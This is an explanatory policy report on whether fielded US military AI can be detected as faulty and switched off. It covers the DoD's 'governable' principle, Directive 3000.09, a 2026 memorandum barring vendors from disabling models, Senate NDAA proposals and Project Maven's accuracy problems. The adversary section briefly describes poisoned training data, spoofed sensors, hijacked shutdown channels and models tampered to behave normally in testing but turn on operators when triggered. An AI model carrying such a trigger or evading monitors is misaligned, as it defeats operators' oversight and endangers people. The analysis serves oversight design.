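# Switching off military AI already in use: what deactivation requirements demand and how well they work

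## What it means to require that a fielded AI system can be switched off

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out objects in drone footage, steer uncrewed vehicles, guide weapons and draft plans. Under a deactivation requirement, the people who build and run such software must keep a way to stop it once it is fielded, meaning used in real operations rather than in development or testing. In the United States, the requirement dates from February 2020, when the Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI. It is part of the fifth principle, "governable," and applies to office software as well as weapons because the principles cover both combat and non-combat functions.

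In *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, the Department of Defense says it will build AI that does its intended job and can "detect and avoid unintended consequences." It must also be possible to "disengage or deactivate" any system in use that starts behaving in ways nobody intended.

The four verbs require different things. Detecting means that an operator, an analyst or an automatic check identifies the unintended consequence. Avoiding means acting early enough to prevent it. The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, the 2019 text from which the Department of Defense took its own principles, describes two ways of doing this when a system strays outside the conditions it was meant for. The system can halt, or it can refer the matter back to a human operator. Disengaging means stopping a current action or turning off one function while the rest keeps running,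 as when an operator turns off automatic target cueing on a drone that goes on flying and filming. Deactivating means taking the system out of use altogether. These last two definitions follow ordinary usage, since the 2020 text does not define the verbs. Nor does the glossary in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets the rules for operational testing of AI and repeats the principle nearly word for word.

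The requirement applies when a system behaves in unintended ways, whether or not it has hurt anyone yet. It calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate the system but doesn't specify who must do so or how quickly. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, summarized "governable" as "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate," according to PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*. His summary omits the detection requirement, although an off switch is of little use to someone who doesn't know that anything is wrong.

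Five years on, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that none of the five principles yet has clear, established standards for testing. It also describes a case that an off switch doesn't settle, in which commanders badly want a system for an upcoming operation and sending it could save lives, but it has already shown unintended behavior several times. The guidebook leaves open whether they should send it.

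### Learned and rule-based software

Much of the difficulty comes from the kind of software involved. Older air-defense systems such as the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis run on if-then rules that programmers wrote. A given input produces a given output, and engineers can work out afterwards why, according to a 2026 policy paper by the advocacy group ARI.

Such code can still fail badly. On February 25, 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, traced the miss to a single calculation. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second, then converted the count to a decimal number with only 24 bits of precision. The conversion introduced a small error that grew the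 longer the computer ran. After about 100 hours the clock was off by a third of a second, which shifted the area the radar searched for the Scud by 687 meters.

Once the investigators knew the cause, they could calculate that a battery would start losing track of Scuds after about 20 hours of continuous running. Turning the system off and on took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. Programmers could correct the one calculation without changing anything else.

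A learned system offers none of this. Its behavior depends on many numerical parameters that come from training on data, not from a programmer. The Department of Defense's guidebook gives the example of a vehicle that might brake at any patch of a certain red, whatever its shape, because that shade was enough for its vision software to pick out stop signs in training. Developers can't fix this by deleting a line of code, because nobody wrote one that says "stop at red." They can retrain the model on better examples, but according to the Department of Defense manual, the same training data can yield different models on different runs. A retrained model may therefore differ from the old one in ways unrelated to the fault, so testers have to start again. Restarting the computer would have fixed the Patriot for another 20 hours, but restarting a learned system reloads the same parameters.

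A learned system can also fail without any visible sign, because it keeps producing answers in the usual format instead of crashing. ARI warns that a targeting model moved to unfamiliar surroundings will give confident but wrong outputs, with nothing to flag them. The usual cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it encounters in use. Every copy of a model has the same parameters, so a fault in one drone is present in the whole fleet. The exception is software that keeps learning after fielding, because its copies can become different, but the guidebook describes such software as not yet widespread.

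Faults in rule-based systems, like those in learned systems, can go unnoticed and affect many units. The Patriot's error grew for four days while the battery kept running, and Israeli crews had found the same drift in theirs. But engineers could find the cause and calculate how long a battery could run before the error grew too large. The people in charge of a learned system may have to stop it without knowing what caused a fault or how long the system can safely run.

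### Four means of compliance

In the Department of Defense manual, testers must support "automated alert or disengage systems" and the capability to return to earlier versions or safer modes. That covers monitoring, rollback and fallback modes. The remaining means is degraded operations, which concerns the mission more than the machine. (The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, until test procedures for them mature. Chatbot-style models therefore fall outside it.)

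An invented uncrewed supply truck, with a learned model at the wheel, can illustrate all four.

Monitoring is a separate check on the system while it operates. On the truck, a small program compares the planned path with readings from a laser rangefinder and raises an alarm if the path passes within a meter of an obstacle. The Department of Defense's guidebook calls this technique runtime assurance and describes it as a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomous software, with authority to force it into a fail-safe condition. Someone has to write the rules that constrain the learned software, and the guidebook counts defining the safety boundary and checking it in real time as a significant challenge. A monitor can easily check the distance to a wall, but it has no comparable sensor to confirm that the vehicle ahead is an enemy vehicle.

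A fallback mode is the simpler behavior that takes over when the main function stops or fails. When the alarm sounds, a short hand-written routine brakes the truck, steers it to the roadside and leaves it idling there. This is the truck's safe state, the condition a stop is meant to produce. Idling at the roadside is a poor safe state on a road under shellfire, so designers have to choose one that suits where the truck will operate.

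Rollback replaces the current version of the model with an earlier one, on one truck or on all of them. If this week's update causes the swerving, technicians reload last week's model. This works only if last week's model was sound, and the swap takes time. According to GAO, crews in the 1991 war had to shut a Patriot down for one to two hours to install each software change. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, part of the department's toolkit for responsible AI (RAI), requires teams to have procedures for rollback, disengaging and deactivating, and to consider whether an update will mean risky downtime.

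Degraded operations means carrying on without the stopped function or with a less capable substitute. Soldiers drive the trucks themselves and make fewer trips, which works only if they can still drive them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a 2026 memo on military planning and targeting aids, that repeated deference to AI recommendations may erode operators' capacity to do the work unaided. A unit whose operators have lost that capacity can't switch the system off without also losing the function it performs.

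### The time condition

A stop that arrives late is no stop. For any of these means to work, the following has to hold:

time to detect + time to decide + time to deliver the command + time to reach a safe state < time to harm

Time to harm runs from the first sign of a fault to the point where nobody can prevent the damage. The 2020 principle contains no such condition, but car engineers have long worked with one. ISO 26262, the safety standard for car electronics, defines a "fault tolerant time interval" as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. A car's safety mechanisms must detect the fault and react within that interval. The chipmaker Texas Instruments explains in a technical manual that the interval determines how often the checks must run. If a check runs every two seconds, a fault can go undetected for up to two seconds before anyone or anything can respond.

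The right-hand side of the inequality is less certain than it looks. According to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024), carmakers can record definitively when a fault begins but rely on subjective judgment for when the hazard begins, even with decades of crash data from public roads. The car industry also measures the interval from the fault, whereas the condition above measures it from the first sign of a problem. A silent fault can therefore cause harm before the interval in that condition begins.

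All the figures below are invented. Suppose a guided munition is eight seconds from its target, a truck, when its aim point starts to drift toward a bus. The safe state is for the munition to land on empty ground beside the road. Now suppose a planning tool has drafted a convoy route over a bridge that closed last month, and the convoy leaves in ten hours. The safe state is a new route that staff officers have worked out by hand.

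| Step | Munition, human decides | Munition, automatic stop | Planning tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 2.0 s | 2.0 s | 3 h |
| Decide | 5.0 s | 0.1 s | 2 h |
| Deliver the command | 0.5 s | 0.1 s | 0.5 h |
| Reach a safe state | 2.0 s | 2.0 s | 2.5 h |
| Total | 9.5 s | 4.2 s | 8 h |
| Time to harm | 8 s | 8 s | 10 h |
| In time? | No, 1.5 s late | Yes | Yes, 2 h to spare |

If a person decides whether to stop the munition, it hits the bus. Five seconds is also not much time for that decision. ARI estimates that a person needs at least roughly three seconds for a basic grasp of a situation and gains real understanding up to about seven. It wants Congress to guarantee a human five seconds before any autonomous lethal engagement, with exceptions for time-critical defenses. Those figures rest partly on a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, so how well they fit weapons crews is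 a guess. An automatic stop would keep the munition clear of the bus, but it removes the human from the decision. Even an automatic stop can't correct for a fault that first appears in the last 4.2 seconds, and the only safeguard against such a fault is the choice of whether to launch. The Defense Innovation Board anticipated this problem. It noted that the military may already use non-AI systems that it "cannot turn off or call back after a certain point," and worried that a stricter standard for AI could constrain the department.

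For the planning tool, the weakest step is detecting the mistake. If the night shift accepts the draft without checking it and the mistake surfaces after six hours instead of three, the total comes to 11 hours and the convoy has already left. Rosen and Anderson-Samways regard such over-trust, known as automation bias, as a particular danger in tools that combine many analytical steps into one recommendation. The decision to act can also be slow. Tradewind AI's *Responsibility Flows Questionnaire*, also from the department's toolkit, has teams name in advance who orders a rollback and who decides to deactivate. A team that hasn't done so will spend part of its ten hours finding out. Even after the tool is switched off, somebody still has to recall the plan it produced from every unit that holds a copy.

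The Patriot failure is a real case of the same inequality. Israeli data showing the drift reached the Army's Patriot office on February 11, 1991. The office released corrected software on February 16, but it took ten more days to reach Dhahran by air and road. The fix took 15 days in all, and the Scud struck on the 14th day. Any crew could have stopped the drift sooner by rebooting its battery, which took a minute and a half, had it known to. GAO found that Army officials assumed nobody ran the batteries for so long, and that their February 21 warning about "very long run times" did not specify how long that was.

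### How an adversary can interfere

Unlike car designers, military designers must plan for an enemy who wants the safety mechanism to fail and who has four broad ways to attack it.

An enemy can hide a fault so that it causes harm before anyone detects it. They can corrupt the training data so that a model learns a subtle error, or feed it spoofed sensor readings in the field. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also describe models tampered with to behave normally in testing and act against their operators only when a particular trigger appears. Researchers have observed this behavior in experiments with frontier models, and it can survive standard safety measures. A monitor that checks only for the faults its designers imagined will probably miss it too.

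An enemy can also cut the command link by jamming the radio. An operator who has noticed a fault and is ready to act then cannot get the shutdown order to the vehicle. An onboard monitor avoids this problem because its command never leaves the vehicle, but it acts without human input.

An enemy can exploit the safeguard by triggering false stops. If a vehicle brakes when it sees a certain red, a bucket of paint can halt a convoy. Even a well-built monitor is vulnerable once the enemy has worked out its limits, because pushing the system just past them triggers the fallback. The time condition doesn't prevent this, since it covers stops that come too late but not stops that should never have happened. It makes the problem worse by encouraging more sensitive monitors, which detect real faults sooner but are also easier to set off.

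The worst case is an enemy seizing the stop mechanism, because whoever controls the channel for fleet-wide shutdown or rollback can ground every vehicle at once, block a genuine stop, or load a bad version in place of a good one. The Department of Defense's guidebook lists software updates and datalinks among the dependencies that adversaries can exploit. It also counts runtime assurance as a partial defense, since a monitor can verify commands and take over from corrupted code. Stronger access controls on the channel help as well, but every added password or second signature lengthens the time needed to decide on a stop and deliver it. A munition crew that is already 1.5 seconds late has no time for these steps, although a planning staff with two hours to spare does.

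## How the US military requirement was written and changed, 2019 to 2026

In October 2019, the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the secretary of defense, recommended that AI systems be able to "detect and avoid unintended harm or disruption." It also recommended that they allow "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" when they show "unintended escalatory or other behavior." The Department of Defense adopted an edited version of this text in February 2020.

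The department replaced "harm or disruption" with "consequences," which is broader because a consequence need not hurt anyone. It also cut "escalatory or other" from the draft's phrase "escalatory or other behavior." The phrase already covered any behavior, so the cut didn't change the requirement's scope, but it removed a prompt for engineers to consider escalation, in which software makes a conflict worse, for example by treating a flock of birds on radar as an attack and responding to it.

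The department also cut the draft's words "human or automated," which had made clear that a machine could carry out the stop. A program whose only stop is a button for the operator complies with the adopted text, even where no operator could press it in time, as with the munition eight seconds from its target. The same program would have complied with the draft, because of the word "or," but the draft would at least have drawn designers' attention to the automatic option. The department made the text firmer in one respect, by changing the board's "should" to "will."

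The department does not appear to have explained any of these edits publicly. It may have wanted the extra room that the vaguer wording leaves, since the board had worried that a stricter standard for AI than for other weapons could constrain the department, but this is only a guess. The board also wrote that some of its principles might override others depending on the context.

NATO's 2021 AI strategy adopted the American wording but loosened it. Its governability principle also includes the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, but it calls only for the ability to take steps, such as disengaging or deactivating a system, when that system misbehaves. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of other states have endorsed, also treats switching off as one possible response. The declaration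 is not legally binding. A state that responds to a misbehaving system by supervising it more closely could claim to satisfy both texts, whereas the American principle requires the ability to switch the system off.

The Department of Defense (2021) reaffirmed the five principles in a May memorandum from its deputy secretary. The provision most relevant to stopping a system is a plan for a testing framework with "real-time monitoring, algorithm confidence metrics, and user feedback." A confidence metric is a model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. It is poor evidence after a distribution shift, so operators would then have to rely mainly on monitoring and user feedback to detect problems. The memorandum allows 14 days to name the members of a working council and 150 days to finish a strategy, but sets no deadline for any fielded system to have a working stop.

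### What a weapon must do

Weapons are subject to older, more specific rules, now set out in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 directive of the same number. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The directive covers both, and it repeats the "governable" principle in full as a rule for any AI inside them.

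Under the directive's most concrete rule on stopping, a weapon should complete an engagement (an attack on a particular target) within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing." Testing and training have to give "sufficient confidence" that it will. The 2012 version had a similar rule, so a duty to stop applied to weapons long before the AI principles existed. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, the department's news report on the revision, wrote that the core of the directive "remains unchanged."

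Suppose a commander sends out a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives onto it, to look for an enemy radar. The search is limited to 30 minutes and a five-by-five-kilometer square. If the munition finds no radar in 30 minutes, it has reached a limit it can measure with a clock, and the rule requires it to break off or request instructions. If the enemy has jammed its radio, it can't request instructions, so it must break off.

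But if the munition's learned model misclassifies a grain dryer as a radar after 12 minutes, nothing triggers the rule and the munition dives. The time and place are within limits, and the software has classified the target as valid. False satellite-navigation signals could similarly defeat the geographic limit by making a munition outside the square register a position inside it. The rule works for limits that a weapon can check reliably, and whether a target is really a radar isn't one of them. The directive also doesn't specify a safe state. After a munition terminates its engagement, it is still an armed drone with a draining battery, and the people who design and operate it have to decide where it goes.

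The directive comes closest to the time condition in its glossary, which defines an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon as one that lets operators intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur." This sets a time limit in principle, but gives no number of seconds and no method for calculating one. The definition also covers only one category of weapon, and the department may field autonomous weapons that no operator can override after launch if they pass a senior review. Every weapon must have an interface that shows operators its status and gives them clear procedures to "activate and deactivate system functions." For a munition without a radio link, operators may be able to use those procedures only before launch.

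### Testing, review and waivers

Before an autonomous weapon that needs senior review reaches the field, officials must verify that someone is monitoring for changes in its surroundings, data inputs and use. Tests must also have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough for "timely correction of any unintended system behaviors."

For a learned system, reprogramming usually means retraining, and the directive partly accounts for the side effects. After any change, testers must confirm that critical safety features still work. The director of operational test and evaluation, whose office tests weapons under realistic conditions, can order further tests of any new operating state. If the new algorithms differ so much that they fall outside what senior officials approved, the weapon needs a new review. A team that retrains a misbehaving weapon in a day may therefore wait far longer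 for permission to field the new version. Until then, the team has to roll back to a version with a known fault or do without the weapon.

The weapon must pass senior review before formal development and again before fielding. In the first review, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. In the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

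Many weapons are exempt from both rounds of review. The exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised weapons that shoot down incoming missiles and similar threats to defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or deployed drones. An armed drone counts as semi-autonomous if its learned model highlights vehicles for an operator to choose from, so no senior official reviews its stop mechanism under this process.

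In cases of "urgent military need," any one of the four officials may ask the deputy secretary to waive the review. A waiver removes only the review and its checklist, so the officials no longer have to verify the monitoring or the speed of reprogramming. The design rules still apply, including the requirement that the weapon terminate an engagement or seek operator input. A provision written by members of Congress and collected in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, would require the secretary to notify the defense committees of any waiver within 30 days. The notice would give the reasons, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last.

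### Which documents bind

The department's responsible AI toolkit is less binding and more practical. Teams that follow Tradewind AI's checklist for systems already in use set up procedures for shutdown and rollback. They also monitor for drift in the data, changes in the operating context and loss of skill among operators, and confirm that this monitoring would detect unintended consequences.

Under the checklist, teams should also decide in advance what conditions will trigger a system's automatic retirement, and make sure that nobody uses the leftover hardware, software or data to cause harm. They should record near misses in a shared incident repository so that other projects can learn from them. These steps are sensible, but teams complete the checklist themselves, and it names no official who can reject a poor answer.

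| Document | What it covers | Force | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical principles, 2020 | All of the department's AI | Department policy, without test standards | Nobody named |
| Department of Defense memorandum, 2021 | All of the department's AI | Orders to offices, mostly to produce plans | The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, as coordinator |
| Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Binding, though the deputy secretary can waive the senior review | Senior officials and the operational test office |
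| Manual 5000.101, 2024 | Operational testing of AI, except generative AI and reinforcement learning | Binding on testers | The operational test office |
| Tradewind AI toolkit | Any AI project | Advice | The project team |

Directive 3000.09 is binding only inside the department. A program manager who ignores it disobeys department policy, but the department can rewrite that policy without asking Congress.

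Neither the directive nor the testing manual covers a planning tool built on a chatbot-style model, because the tool isn't a weapon and the manual leaves out generative AI. Of the documents above, that leaves the principle, a memorandum about plans and a voluntary checklist. The directive also excludes unarmed vehicles such as the hypothetical supply truck, though the manual would still cover the truck's learned driving model if it didn't involve reinforcement learning.

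There is little public evidence on whether programs comply. In the directive, the department assigned two of its offices to write "concrete, testable requirements" for the ethical principles. Two years later there were still no clear test standards, so an auditor has little to measure programs against. Neither GAO nor the Pentagon's Inspector General appears to have published an audit of whether fielded AI systems can be stopped.

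The senior reviews are also hard for outsiders to examine. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to share information about specific weapons under review. Outsiders can read the questions that reviewers must ask, but they can't find out whether a weapon ever failed review because its stop function didn't work.

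### The 2026 presidential memorandum

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It mainly aims to speed up AI adoption, but it also requires all the AI these agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable." It defines a system as controllable if people can monitor its operation and results and take "corrective action" when needed.

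This definition provides for detecting faults better than the 2020 principle does, but it is weaker on stopping them. Monitoring outcomes can expose an otherwise unnoticed fault in a targeting aid, because the strikes based on it go wrong. But "corrective action" could mean switching the system off, retraining it or sending its users a warning. A system that engineers can retrain within a week but nobody can stop immediately would arguably count as controllable. The memorandum neither repeals nor mentions the 2020 principles.

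The memorandum's definition of robustness is in tension with the idea of stopping. A robust system maintains its performance "under a variety of circumstances, including outside intended operating conditions." The Defense Innovation Board had described a system that halts, or hands the matter to a person, when it is outside those conditions. A designer can reconcile the two, for example by letting a drone keep flying through unexpected rain but making it halt when its camera fails. Someone still has to decide when continuing becomes more dangerous than stopping, and the memorandum gives no guidance on that.

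The memorandum's most contested provision restricts who can disable or change military AI. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the White House ordered agencies to ensure that no company or adversary has "the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that US forces depend on "without Federal Government knowledge and approval." Agencies are to do this through contract clauses or other means. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies, with waivers of up to a year where national security requires them.

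The wording is ambiguous. If "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" applies only to modifying a system, a company is barred from having any shutdown capability, even for use on the government's orders. If the phrase applies to the whole list, a company may keep a shutdown capability and use it with permission. The second reading fits the apparent purpose better. Under either reading, a company that hosts a model on its own servers can always turn it off, so strict compliance probably means running the model on machines the government controls.

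### Does the vendor ban make a stop harder?

A company that supplies the same model to many customers may notice a fault before any of them does, and it often has the earlier version needed for a rollback. Suppose it discovers on a Saturday night that last week's update has been garbling map coordinates. It could disable the model within minutes if the ban didn't require it to first reach an official who can approve the shutdown.

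The ban affects the time condition by lengthening the time to decide. This makes no difference for the munition, because no vendor could have stepped in within eight seconds. For the planning tool there were two hours to spare, so a 30-minute approval would do no harm, but if approval waited until Monday morning, the convoy would go to a closed bridge.

The counterargument is that the military chain of command should control the switch. An officer is more likely than a vendor to know whether troops are relying on the tool, and stopping it at the wrong time can get people killed too. A company may want to withdraw a system for reasons other than a fault, such as a dispute over the terms of use. An enemy could also seize control of a shutdown channel that runs through a company's network.

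This argument is convincing about who should decide on a shutdown, but much less convincing about whether that person will be able to carry it out. Barring a vendor from switching off a model doesn't give an officer a working way to do it. The officer must first learn of the fault, and then needs a copy of the earlier model and someone who can load it. The memorandum doesn't stop vendors from watching for faults and reporting them, but it doesn't require them to. A contract could require the company to report a serious fault within an hour and name a duty officer who can approve a shutdown at any time. Without such terms, the ban removes a shutdown method that might have worked and relies on the military having built another.

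### The overdue update to Directive 3000.09

The White House also gave the secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. The 90 days ran out on September 3, 2026. By early December there was no public sign of a new version, so the 2023 text still appears to be in force. The department may have issued something it hasn't released, since the memorandum also calls for a classified annex. Work on autonomy has continued, and Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on December 2 that officials were pressing ahead with a new command for it.

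The update's definitions may affect deactivation more than any new rule about switches. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favors updating the existing definitions. CSIS goes further and proposes treating the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Software that only recommends targets or drafts plans could then fall under the directive and need the deactivation procedures and monitoring that weapons already have. The update could also reduce what the directive requires by dropping the paragraph that applies the "governable" principle to weapons. The memorandum requires only that the update be consistent with the memorandum's own policies, which do not include the principle.

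### The Senate's text and the test office

Congress could settle some of this by law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules for autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill, for fiscal 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), systems would have to:

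- let human operators supervise them, with methods for intervening or terminating
- include fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection

The draft would also write the senior review into law and create a repository for system failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

How strict such rules are depends on their qualifiers. The committee took substantial parts of its text from Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026). The bill requires a means of termination only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design." Under that wording, the Pentagon could lawfully field a munition that nobody can recall, on the grounds that its design has no radio.

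The qualifiers can be used to avoid the requirement, but they also reflect a practical limit. Kelly's bill calls for manual control when an enemy has jammed or spoofed a system, but jamming can cut a remote operator off from an uncrewed vehicle. Manual control then works only if someone is aboard or close by, or if the link survives. For most drones, an automatic onboard fallback is a more realistic safeguard, but the bill's list of design requirements doesn't explicitly include one.

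Other parts of the U.S. Senate bill address problems that an off switch doesn't solve. Operators would take regular tests in identifying targets by hand so that they could keep working with the system off. Independent testers would test each unsupervised autonomous weapon against jamming, spoofing and disrupted communications before it was fielded. The incident repository would include cases where a system selected a target against its commander's intent, even if nobody fired. Those cases are especially useful because they reveal a fault while there is still time to act on it. Kelly modeled the repository on aviation safety reporting, but briefings to Congress on its contents would be classified.

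None of this appears to have become law. The committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), but a July 14 vote to clear the way for Senate floor debate failed, with 50 of the 60 votes it needed and 46 against. The House passed its own bill by 216 to 212 on July 22, according to a later Congressional Research Service edition. As of September 1, the last Senate action listed by the bill tracker LegiScan in *US SB4784* (2026) was another motion to take up the bill, on July 27. In early December, the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page still listed no compromise between the two chambers. Unless both chambers pass the same text, the bills lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

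The Pentagon's operational test office would do much of the checking, but the department's budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Under the current directive, the office sets the standards for realistic testing of autonomous weapons and decides what data programs must collect after fielding. The Senate committee would also make it responsible for ensuring that these weapons work against enemies who adapt. Kelly's bill would require it to certify each unsupervised weapon before fielding and to publish testing standards within 18 months.

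The cut has probably not taken effect. Congress has been funding the government through a stopgap, which generally keeps spending near the previous year's level. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), dated December 8, would extend the stopgap to March 19, 2027. If Congress accepts the cut, the damage would be worst for learned systems, because each retraining creates new work for testers. An office with a third of its budget would have to test fewer of those changes, test them less thoroughly or take longer over each one, while units in the field waited for the corrected version.

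## Noticing that a target-recognition model has gone wrong

A target-recognition model learns from labeled pictures to find objects such as tanks or missile launchers in images from drones, satellites and other sensors. It typically draws a box around each object and adds a label and a confidence score. A failing model keeps drawing boxes, so its operators must notice that the boxes are wrong before they can decide to switch it off.

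Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports on an experimental model that Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, described in December 2021. The model first searched for a single surface-to-surface missile, using data from a sensor that viewed the ground at a slant. It then had to search for several missiles, using data from another sensor that viewed the ground from almost directly overhead. Its accuracy was "maybe about 25 percent," Simpson said, but it "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time." He attributed the problem to the training data rather than the algorithm.

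Both numbers are rough, and the article gives neither the number of images nor the model's exact accuracy with the first sensor. Air Force Times repeated the figures in 2026 and attributed them to "real conditions," but Simpson was describing a test. No one was relying on the model, so it did not need to be switched off. The testers could measure the failure because they knew the right answers, but a crew over unfamiliar ground would have had only the model's 90% figure.

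A model can report high confidence in a wrong label because of how most classifiers compute confidence. The model gives each category on its list a raw score, then converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. Suppose it gives an image 4.0 for "missile launcher," 1.5 for "truck" and 0.5 for "building." The usual formula raises the number e to each score and divides each result by their total, which here gives 90%, 7% and 3%. If the image shows an irrigation rig, which isn't on the list, the percentages still add up to 100. The 90% means only that "missile launcher" scored well above the other two labels, and it doesn't measure whether the image resembles anything in the training data.

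### Project Maven's accuracy

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video that analysts had no time to watch. Its detections now feed the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from the software company Palantir that also includes a language model.

The most widely quoted accuracy figures come from a Bloomberg report of February 2024. According to the Kyiv Independent's account of it, soldiers correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven does so about 60% of the time, or 30% in snow. Air Force Times also gives 84% and 60%, but for objects in general, and says Maven's accuracy falls to under 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The difference matters because software that identifies 30% of tanks in snow may do better or worse with trucks in fog.

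A single accuracy figure can also leave out how many of a model's detections are false. A week into Maven's combat trials, the software could identify people, vehicles and buildings with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. But Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, writes that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong. These figures could both be true. For example, if a drone films 100 vehicles and the model detects 80 of them but also marks 100 rocks and shadows as vehicles, it has found 80% of the vehicles, but more than half of its 180 detections are wrong.

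Kraus was reviewing a 2026 book on Maven by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. Another review of the book, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), gives a rate of ten false detections per square kilometer, long after Maven went into use in Ukraine. At that rate, someone searching a 10-by-10-kilometer area would have to reject about 1,000 false detections.

The largest drops came when the models moved to new terrain. According to the same review, models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of yellow dust. In Ukraine, the models struggled with snow and couldn't tell working tanks from ones with their turrets blown off. Manson told The Wire China that detection scores there had fallen to between 10% and 30% before retraining.

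In Somalia, the analysts using the software noticed the problem themselves. Manson explained to Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the software assessed each frame of video separately, so its markings flickered as the model found an object in one frame and lost it in the next. The analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using the software. Kraus writes that the operators disconnected it altogether. This worked well as a way to stop the system. The fault was visible to everyone on the screen, and the analysts went back to watching video unaided, as they had until shortly before. They started using the models again after a specialist joined them and helped adjust the display.

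Recovery in Ukraine took more work. The Americans collected satellite pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and had vendors retrain the models on them. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says this happened "overnight," but she told The Wire China that the scores took time to recover. According to Kraus, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine by May 2022, about three months after the invasion. A single retraining run may well have taken one night, but gathering and labeling the pictures is slower, since one model might need 10,000 of them.

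Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that repeatedly tuning a model for a narrow setting can also make it worse in places where nobody has field-tested it. A unit that takes a model tuned for Ukrainian snow back to the desert would need to check it again.

### What is known about performance now

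No accuracy rate for Maven's image recognition in 2025 or 2026 appears to be public. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which has overseen Maven's vision models, lists among Maven's successes improving them "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance," but its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* gives no numbers for this. The comparison is also hard to make. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to test its models, partly because it lacked a human baseline.

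CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the performance of the whole platform has "improved dramatically" since a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024. Those exercises measured how few people a targeting cell needed, and a cell can get faster without its image models getting more accurate.

Manson told The Wire China that the military has been collecting pictures of Chinese ships since 2023 and that one model can recognize a Chinese destroyer, but that accuracy is still "not where anyone would want it to be." On a boat with only one camera, a drop of sea spray can interrupt the tracking. She also told Bateman that automatic target recognition has not succeeded on the Navy's experimental attack drones.

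Outside checks on these models are just beginning. In September 2024, the agency launched a pilot program to accredit AI models, which evaluates how programs develop and test them (NGA, 2024). MeriTalk reported that it had accredited two by 2025, one of them from Maven. Accreditation can show that a team tested its model properly, but not that the model still works later, over a different coastline. Meanwhile, the Maven Smart System grew from about 20,000 users in May 2025 to more than 100,000 in September 2026 (Harper, 2026).

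### How a monitor looks for trouble

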